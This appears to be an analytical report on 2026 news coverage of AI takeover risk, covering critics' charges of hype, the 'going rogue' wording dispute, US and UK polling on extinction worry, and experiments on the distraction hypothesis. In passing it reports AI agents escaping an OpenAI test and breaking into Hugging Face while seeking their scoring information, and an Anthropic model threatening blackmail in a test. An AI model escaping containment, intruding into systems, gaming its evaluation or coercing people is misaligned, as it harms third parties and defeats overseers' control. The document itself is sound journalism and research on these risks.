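In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the evening news took up the warnings, people with very different politics attacked the coverage. Columnists for NewsBusters and Fox News accused television networks of hysteria, and President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) attacked the coverage from the left. Bode, a technology journalist who is scathing about Musk and large corporations, thought that advertising-dependent media had spread a claim without evidence. He dismissed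 Coxon and the other researchers as lacking the experience or credentials to make such predictions.

Bode accepted that AI is dangerous in other ways. He thought criminals might use it to develop biological weapons or attack a power grid, and that companies would use it to deny people health care or weaken trade unions. He also accepted that automated hacking had become alarmingly fast. He complained that reporters had neglected corruption and deregulation, which he considered the real problem, in favour of a science-fiction plot. He added that Musk and Sam Altman had used the fear to support their call for slower development.

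The critics have good reason to criticise some of the presentation. NBC's "Doomsday warning!" framed the story as frightening before viewers had heard any evidence. Evan Hubinger's 10% figure was a personal judgement that no reporter could check. Industry leaders also got attention easily, and CARMA found that Altman and Musk were already dominating media coverage of AI in the first half of the year.

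But Bode misdescribed the claim he was attacking. He wrote that the researchers expected software to gain human-level awareness or become "sentient". In the statements that made news, Coxon worried about AI that improves itself, and Hubinger about the lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence. Neither worry depends on a machine being aware, so showing that current software is not sentient does not answer them.

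The first argument in the reporters' defense is that they were covering real events that it was their job to report. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems, and METR had investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

Not everyone who gave warnings has something to sell, either. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving, Hinton had resigned from Google three years earlier, and Yoshua Bengio built his reputation as an academic. The fear is also older than the companies. Vernor Vinge voiced it in 1993, and it was becoming more common in New York Times coverage years before OpenAI or Anthropic had a chatbot to promote.

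Neither side's evidence fully supports its conclusion. The incidents show that companies can temporarily lose control of existing systems, but not that extinction is likely. Powerful people could use the warnings to their advantage, as the prominence of Altman and Musk shows, but this does not mean they invented the warnings, and a warning that is useful to a company can also be true. Stocks slipped that month at the prospect of slower AI expansion, though one might expect investors to welcome the warnings if they worked mainly as advertising. This is weak evidence against the advertising explanation, because share prices move for many reasons and a company might accept a short-term loss for rules that protect it later.

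Nobody appears to have published a count of sources for the September coverage like the British one from 2018. Such a count would help to settle who shaped the coverage, but it would need finer categories. Altman, who runs a company, and Coxon, who gave up a job to criticise two companies, would probably both count as "industry". A high share of industry sources could therefore mean either that reporters were repeating companies' publicity or that they were reporting what employees had said publicly against their employers' interests.

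### The argument over "going rogue"

The dispute soon extended to individual words. On 23 September the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, reminded journalists on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told them to avoid language that gives machines human characteristics. The agency had not always followed this advice itself. Its July story on the Hugging Face breach was headlined "OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control".

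The objections came quickly, many from people who work for AI companies. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected several. Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style guide should make such confident claims about metaphysics. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an Associated Press film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. He argued that people often use the language of minds without meaning it literally, and that a style guide should distinguish that from literal use.

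Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further and wrote that AI systems clearly do think and understand. He argued that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Landymore thought that even mentioning the debate over whether AI can think or feel gave too much credit to those who believe it is sentient.

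The four verbs in the guidance raise different questions, which both sides tended to conflate. "Think" and "understand" can describe abilities, and in that sense Ball has a strong case, because people normally count solving a hard mathematical problem as evidence of understanding. "Feel" describes experience, and a correct proof isn't evidence for or against it. "Want" matters most for stories about loss of control. A chess program acts as if it wants to win, and a player who ignores this will lose, whether or not the program has any desires.

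A complete ban on such words could make reports less accurate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how OpenAI would score their test. That is hard to explain without mentioning a goal, and readers who are not told the goal may imagine a worse one, such as revenge.

The objectors have an interest in the outcome because their employers sell systems that supposedly think and understand. But the Associated Press also gave journalists practical advice that does not depend on any theory of the mind. It told them to explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect.

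Anika Collier Navaroli defended the guidance in *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an October advice column for Columbia Journalism Review. She described a young relative who had worked out that a hotel's Wi-Fi password was just a guest's surname and room number. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment" or attained "superintelligence", she wrote, so journalists should not say it of software that finds a way around a barrier.

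The comparison is a good argument against inflated language but a weaker one against attributing thoughts to machines, because the child actually wanted to get online and thought of a way to do it. It also makes the breach seem more innocent than it was. A closer comparison would be a child who broke into another guest's room to get the password.

Navaroli mainly argued that when companies encourage people to see their products as human, they draw attention away from the people who designed the system when something goes wrong. She gave the example of a talking chatbot from OpenAI that sounded like Scarlett Johansson in the film *Her*. Nguyen and Hekman had made the same point in 2022, warning that treating AI as a person makes it easier to avoid asking who is responsible. In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November opinion article for the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, Davis was concerned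 instead that human terms can exaggerate the threat.

### Two wordings of one incident

In her column, Navaroli calls what happened in July "OpenAI's hack" of Hugging Face and rejects the description of AI agents "going rogue". Both phrases are short enough for a headline, but they lead readers to blame different parties.

The phrase "OpenAI's hack" implies that the company was responsible, which is reasonable because it built the agents, gave them a task and failed to contain them. But the phrase also suggests that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face on purpose, so anyone who knew nothing else about the case would mistake the incident for misuse.

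"Going rogue" places responsibility on the agents and leaves out the company, so OpenAI can appear to be a bystander or even another victim. The phrase does convey that nobody ordered the attack, which is what made the incident a loss of control. Banks have long used "rogue trader" similarly, to suggest that one disobedient employee was at fault for a loss, though regulators may still punish the bank for poor supervision.

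A slightly longer sentence avoids both problems: "AI agents escaped from a test run by OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, which the company had not intended." It names the company and makes clear that the attack was unplanned, without suggesting that the agents were rebelling. It also raises the question of why OpenAI's safeguards failed, which reporters can investigate without first deciding whether a machine can think.

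## How worried is the public, and has worry risen?

In September 2026 nearly three in four Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Most earlier polls found lower figures, but their questions were worded differently, which makes a large difference to the results. In polls that repeated a question about the end of humanity, worry was higher in early 2023 than in 2015, fell in 2024 and rose part of the way back in 2025. No repeated question of this kind appears to cover the summer of 2026.

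### The polls of September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Misuse was the bigger worry even two months after the Hugging Face attack, though people who chose it may have feared loss of control almost as much.

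The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control. Nearly as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers.

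The question about human control measures what people want, and people can want humans to keep control of AI without expecting them to lose it. A Minnesota truck driver in the story mentioned *The Terminator*, but he was mainly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the research company Public First carried out for Politico from 13 to 15 September. In the poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these groups make up 63%, but 37% without those who chose "moderate". About half thought AI leaders who warned of this risk sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

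The same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. All four polls took place within three weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when the subject was leading the news, so they may not reflect what people think when it gets less coverage.

### How much the question matters

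Five questions about AI, all from 2025 and 2026, produced figures from 73% down to 6%.

| What people answered | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 63% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | June 2025 | 43% |
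| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of my two most important issues | May–June 2026 | 6% |

Some of the differences may reflect real changes of opinion between the dates. But the last two figures come from the same poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that a quarter of the voters polled both expected extinction and left AI out of their top two issues. Jain suggested that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. The poll ended in early June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

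People might say they are "concerned" about extinction because it seems likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is very unlikely. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could reasonably give the same answer as someone who thinks it is 50%. It is also easier to agree that AI "could potentially" threaten survival than that it "will" end the human race.

Polls that ask for a numerical probability can also produce very different answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until January 2024) includes two polls from 2023 that asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In March, Public First offered six possible answers for the next hundred years, and the median choice was 1%. In June, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about the period up to 2100, and the median was 15%. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in under three months. The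 answer options probably had a strong effect, because 1% was the third-lowest of Public First's six, and people with no firm view often choose something near the middle.

People may also agree with almost any scenario a pollster describes. In an October 2025 survey reported by Android Central (2025), most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so some people must have given both answers. Both could be true, but the usual argument that AI will destroy humanity depends on machines becoming more intelligent than people.

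People mention catastrophe less often when they answer in their own words. When Fox News asked voters in May 2023 for their reaction to AI, the most common type of answer was that it was frightening or dangerous, but only 16% said so. Gallup doesn't mention AI when it asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" According to *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026), the most common answers in February were government and political leadership (29%), immigration (20%), the economy in general (11%) and inflation (8%). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 31% named an economic problem in the reading dated 1 September 2026, a week before Coxon resigned.

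The Gallup question is close to the one McCombs and Shaw used to study agenda-setting, so it is a good test of whether AI has become important to the public. It does not measure fear well, because someone who is frightened of AI can still think inflation is a bigger problem today.

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check a YouGov poll in which 46% had been concerned about AI ending the human race. Only 8% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said they worried about AI's negative effects a lot or nearly all the time in their daily lives, while 21% worried a fair amount and 71% only a little or not at all. A typical American may therefore express concern about extinction when a pollster raises it but seldom think about it otherwise.

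### What people thought before 2015

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI are rare. Surveys about computers go back further, but most asked how computers affected jobs and everyday life. In Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), most respondents felt unable to escape the influence of computers, and more than a third thought computers dehumanised society to some extent.

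*A survey of attitudes toward computers* describes two studies about a decade apart. The 1970 study found that people in North America saw computers as either "beneficial tools of mankind" or "awesome thinking machines". The later study, in Australia, found unease about the control computers could have over people's lives. Respondents may have been thinking of a bank or government department using a computer to make decisions about them, rather than of machines escaping their operators. Because the studies covered different continents, the difference between them does not show a trend.

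The longest usable poll series on AI starts in 1987, when the company Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether computers with artificial intelligence would do more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of both. Monmouth University repeated the question in 2015 and 2023.

| Effect on society | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Equal amounts | 29% | 43% | 46% |
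| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |

The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed in 36 years. Optimism declined, and more people expected AI to do as much harm as good. In a separate series with similar answers, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans now think AI does more harm than good.

But the same wording can mean different things in different years. The question began, "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". In 1987 this described a distant possibility, but by January 2023, 60% of Americans had heard of products such as ChatGPT. The question also covers harm in general, including lost jobs, so the answers cannot show whether fear of losing control grew.

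### Fear for humanity's survival since 2015

Monmouth also asked how worried people were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In the spring of 2015, when Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings were recent news, 44% were very or somewhat worried. By late January 2023 the figure was 55%, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25% (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). Both were national telephone polls of adults, so the comparison is fair. Their samples were fairly small, however, and the true increase in the share who were very or somewhat worried could be from about 4 to 18 points.

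The increase came before the best-known warnings of 2023. Monmouth finished its interviews before Microsoft's Bing chatbot made headlines, before the open letter calling for a pause and before Geoffrey Hinton left Google. Monmouth's two readings are almost eight years apart, so they cannot show whether worry rose gradually or jumped after ChatGPT's launch. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, 50% of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. That figure falls between Monmouth's two but is not directly comparable, because the poll asked about a different claim and people find it easier to agree with a statement than to describe themselves as worried.

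YouGov, an online polling company, has asked a similar question several times since the pause letter: how concerned people are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure comes from a YouGov (2023) survey of 20,810 adults, taken less than two weeks after the letter. The second comes from a YouGov (2023) survey in the week OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. MarketingProfs reported the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published the last two. The later surveys were much smaller, and the 2025 results may differ slightly because at least the June survey covered only citizens. The ten-point fall by the end of 2024 is hard to explain by chance. The six-point rise in the spring of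 2025 is less certain, because each of those two polls had a margin of error of about four points.

In March 2026 YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This result does not belong in the series, because some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The series therefore ends a year before the Hugging Face attack and cannot show whether September's 73% was a rise.

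In Britain, YouGov has asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence, and 7% did in February 2022, but 17% did in 2023, just after the Statement on AI Risk. AI was the only cause that more people chose than the year before. YouGov (2023) also found that support for government contingency plans for threats from robots and AI had risen from 27% in 2016 to 64%. But far more people, 55%, still chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, and people were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetime.

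### Concern about AI in general

Pew Research Center has the best survey series on general feelings about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share of Americans who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows that the share then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026.

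According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question was worded differently and gave examples of what AI programs do. Leaving out 2021 would not change the conclusion, because almost all of the rise came after December 2022, when the question already had the same wording as in later surveys.

In Gallup's series, by contrast, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The two series could both be right, because someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still think it does as much good as harm. Neither series shows a steady rise in public hostility to AI since 2023.

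Fear for jobs has grown more consistently in the past two years. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a larger rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a late-July article from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reported that voters leaned towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI falling out of human control. The share who said AI made them feel worried had fallen over three years to around four in ten, which is another reason not to infer a trend from any single question.

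### Differences by party, age and use of AI

Republicans used to be at least as worried as Democrats that AI might threaten humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, reported by Business Insider, 70% of Donald Trump's voters thought AI put civilisation at risk, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) reported another poll from that summer, in which 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats believed AI could someday threaten the human race.

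By 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Trump had called the danger a hoax in mid-September, and some Republicans may have followed him. In a June poll by YouGov (2026), 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans. The two polls used different wording and sampling methods, so they cannot establish whether Republicans changed their minds. Trump's posts also cannot explain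 the whole gap between the parties, because in March 46% of Democrats already worried that a technology would end humanity, compared with 37% of Republicans.

Age differences have changed too. In early 2023, 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried about AI threatening humanity, compared with 46% of those under 35. Young adults have since become much more negative about AI in general. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 65 and over hardly changed, from 61% to 59%. AP-NORC found more concern about AI's speed among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

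Worry about work may explain much of this. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years, and a 22-year-old looking for a first job has more to lose than a retired person. The change is not evidence that young people have become especially afraid of machines escaping control.

Heavy users of AI tend to view it less negatively. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 34% of heavy users had negative views of AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Using AI may reassure people, but people who already dislike it are also less likely to use it.

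People who say they know a lot about AI can be more worried about it than others. In YouGov's survey from late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. These people rated their own knowledge, and there cannot have been many of them in a sample of 1,110. Formal education seemed to reduce worry in Monmouth's 2015 poll, in which 28% of college graduates were worried about AI threatening humanity's existence, compared with 54% of people with no more than a high-school education.

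### Other countries

No recent survey appears to have asked people in several countries the same question about losing control of AI, and comparing separate national polls can be misleading. In the spring of 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 17% of Britons chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. These figures are not directly comparable, because Americans could express concern about AI without ranking it against other threats, whereas Britons could choose only three causes.

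When YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three causes in August 2025, their answers on older dangers were close to those the British had given two years earlier. In both countries 55% chose nuclear war. Climate change came next, with 34% in the United States and 38% in Britain, followed by pandemics with 26% and 29%, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the earlier British survey.

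Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem in their own words. The main answers in *The World's Most Important Problem* (February 2026) were the economy, work, governance and safety. As in the United States, these are problems people encounter in daily life. An open question like this would probably miss much of the moderate concern about AI.

### Did worry follow the news?

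Some changes in opinion match the coverage well. The large rise in Pew's surveys came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, when news about AI was growing rapidly. YouGov's figure for fear of extinction was highest just after the pause letter, fell as the theme faded from the news in 2024, and recovered in June 2025, the month after headlines about an Anthropic model that threatened blackmail in a test.

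In other polls, concern did not follow news coverage. Concern in Pew's series stayed almost level from 2023 to 2026, although coverage of loss of control faded and returned. Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry in April 2023 and again in early June, just after the Statement on AI Risk put extinction in the headlines. The share who worried at least a fair amount rose only from 29% to 32%.

The summer of 2026 offers a better test, because Quinnipiac asked the same question about AI's effect on people's daily lives before and after the incidents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a growing number of people expected more harm than good. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face and weeks of warnings on television, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. Fear of losing control of AI may still have risen, because people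 could become more afraid of a distant catastrophe without changing their minds about chatbots at work or school.

Two polls about AI's speed do not show whether opinion changed. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and in September AP-NORC found 64%. These figures are hard to compare because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose. Without them, about 75% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

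Even a perfect match between news coverage and public worry would not prove that the coverage caused the worry. Millions of people tried ChatGPT in the first half of 2023, and this may have alarmed them more than anything they read. ChatGPT also gave journalists a reason to write more about AI, so coverage and worry could have risen together without either causing the other.

Fear of extinction can also rise as part of a general change of mood. Between March and June 2025, when YouGov's figure for concern about extinction rose by six points, the shares of Americans very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, declining creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by about five points. The blackmail headlines had little to do with most of these concerns, so a broad loss of enthusiasm for AI would explain the pattern at least as well as the headlines would.

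In both 2015 and 2023, Monmouth found no substantial difference in worry about AI between people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI and people who had heard little or nothing. News about AI could still have increased people's worry, since those who follow it differ from others in ways that could hide the effect. In 2015, for example, college graduates were much more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and they were also less worried about it.

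## Does the way the news presents AI risk change what people believe?

People who read alarming headlines about AI become slightly more likely to believe that it could cause a catastrophe. The largest test so far found no consistent sign that the headlines make them worry less about harms AI already causes. But researchers measured these effects after a single short exposure, and every experiment took place before the incidents of summer 2026.

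### The argument that extinction is a distraction

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who replied to the editorial, quotes its main claims in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology companies, because it attracts investment and "weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

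According to the distraction hypothesis, time spent on the risk of extinction would take time away from problems that people could solve today, because newspapers have limited room for stories about AI and legislatures have limited time for bills. Reporters can document a biased hiring program and politicians can write rules against it, but nobody can inspect a superhuman machine that does not exist.

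On 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, the news site The Intercept published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). Lennard argued that talk of extinction was convenient for the executives whether or not they believed their own warnings, because it let them avoid dealing with known harms. The warnings had also come just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. This argument is harder to rebut than an accusation of bad faith, since it could be true even if every executive were sincere.

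The science writer Philip Ball made a similar claim the same day in his column *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). The academic ethicists described in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* also blamed reporters for inviting such predictions. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the whole idea of existential risk from AI an "ideological distraction".

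But fear of catastrophe can also lead people to demand more regulation. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, also published on 14 September, Futrelle (2026) took recent reports about AI's destructive power as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. His article appeared in The Nation, a left-wing magazine whose readers probably overlap with The Intercept's. If many people react as he did, the warnings would strengthen the case for regulating the industry, contrary to what Nature's editors feared.

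Price objected to the editorial on different grounds. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. That accident killed seven people, whereas an existential catastrophe would threaten eight billion. Price suggested that the acceptable risk of such a catastrophe should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he estimated at about 1 in 10 million.

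Price accepted that it was reasonable, in general, to worry that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. But he thought this concern did not apply to AI, where the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. He concluded that people who want to dismiss the risk must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to take it seriously.

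Price's argument gives a good reason to pay some attention to extinction even if it is unlikely, but it does not show that doing so takes no attention away from present risks. Price recommended working on present and future risks together, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also thought people should discuss both. In 2023, neither side had tested whether people can worry about both at once.

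### A test with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part more than once.

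The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality or sensationalism.

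The participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines.

| Effect of reading extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
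| Immediate harm is likely (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a modest change equivalent to one person in four moving up one point. The evidence for an increase was weaker when the same question used a ten-point scale.

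Only one of the figures for immediate harm is negative, though all of them should be if extinction headlines distracted people from those harms. In Study 1, the headlines even made people more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm, perhaps because any bad news about a technology makes its other dangers more believable.

Immediate harms also remained the larger worry. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The ten-year limit may account for part of this gap, because someone who expects a catastrophe in 2050 should rate it as unlikely within ten years. People gave the two kinds of harm similar scores for impact, which is surprising if one of them could end humanity. Some people may not have taken the extreme scenarios literally.

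### The result that did not fit

The only negative figure is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that harms such as bias and misinformation would matter less if they occurred. The distraction hypothesis predicts this result. Contrast is a plausible explanation, since a biased hiring program may look less serious to someone who has just read that AI could kill everyone.

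The fall could also be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had listed 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. With that many, three or four would be expected to pass the usual test of statistical significance even if the headlines had no effect, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for the number of tests. The adjusted probability of getting a fall this large by chance was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Of the eight results in the table, only the two for existential harm and the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 had adjusted probabilities clearly below that limit.

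Study 2's result was borderline and needed repeating. Study 3 repeated the test with more people and found a rise of 0.11 points. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect in Study 3 could range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely. The average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

However, half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant in that study rated only one statement about each kind of harm, whereas Study 3's participants were American and rated every statement. The fall might therefore be real among some people or for some harms. The data are good evidence against a large, general distraction effect on readers, but they do not rule out a small one.

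Hoes put the conclusion more carefully than the article's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### What five headlines cannot show

The participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, so the effects might have faded by the next morning. Real coverage can last for weeks, as it did in September 2026. Repetition could strengthen the effects, or people could get used to the warnings.

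Rewriting the headlines in one style made the comparison fairer but less realistic. It would probably have removed phrases like NBC's "Doomsday warning!" The participants were paid members of an online panel. The researchers balanced them by sex and political ideology, but such panels can still differ from the public in age, education and familiarity with technology.

The control group saw no headlines, so comparing it with the extinction group measures the effect of adding extinction stories to what people already know. Critics such as Lennard worry that these stories will replace stories about present harms, which the comparison doesn't test. If an editor runs a piece on extinction instead of one on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, readers lose the information about the arrests even if the extinction piece has no psychological effect.

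The experiments also tested only members of the public, while much of the distraction argument concerns editors and politicians. The evidence from government action is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the Statement on AI Risk, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The Bletchley Park summit, held in the same week, focused much more on extreme risks. Neither case shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

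Finally, the headlines of early 2024 described a danger that was still hypothetical. A report that AI agents have broken into a real company gives readers a new fact, so if they become more worried, they may be responding sensibly to the evidence rather than to how a journalist presented it. An experiment on the 2026 coverage would need to separate these effects, for example by giving every group the same facts about the Hugging Face attack and varying only the description.

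### Longer texts and stronger reactions

A longer and more alarming text can change some opinions within an hour. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned Americans before and after they read several pages of text, between January and May 2026. One group of 97 read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

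Afterwards, this group saw AI's effect on society as more negative and was less confident that testing could make AI safe. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data. A real change fit the answers about society more than 100,000 times better than no change did. For safety testing, it fit 37 times better, which is still strong evidence.

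It was unclear whether the articles had changed anyone's mind about loss of control. The researchers had asked how far people agreed with statements such as "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". The group was small, and the questions on this subject differed before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. People already familiar with the idea may also have had little reason to change their view.

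Unlike the Zurich studies, this part of the experiment had no comparison group that read something else. The researchers only compared people's answers before and after reading. This is a weakness because people who read several pages on the dangers of AI and then face similar questions may guess what the researchers expect.

Some people react more strongly than others. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave the talk, based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys.

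Audience members chose from ranges of probability for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%, but 61% of the audience did not change their answer and the average rose by only six points. The median jumped because it was near the boundary between two ranges.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. A first article on loss of control may likewise affect news readers more than the twentieth.

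However, the survey is weak evidence about the public. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50%. They were also told to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised their estimates. The survey had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

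### Frames and single words

Much smaller differences in presentation have much smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults that randomly varied what people read about AI. Some read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Others read a sentence saying that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). Some read both sentences, and others read neither.

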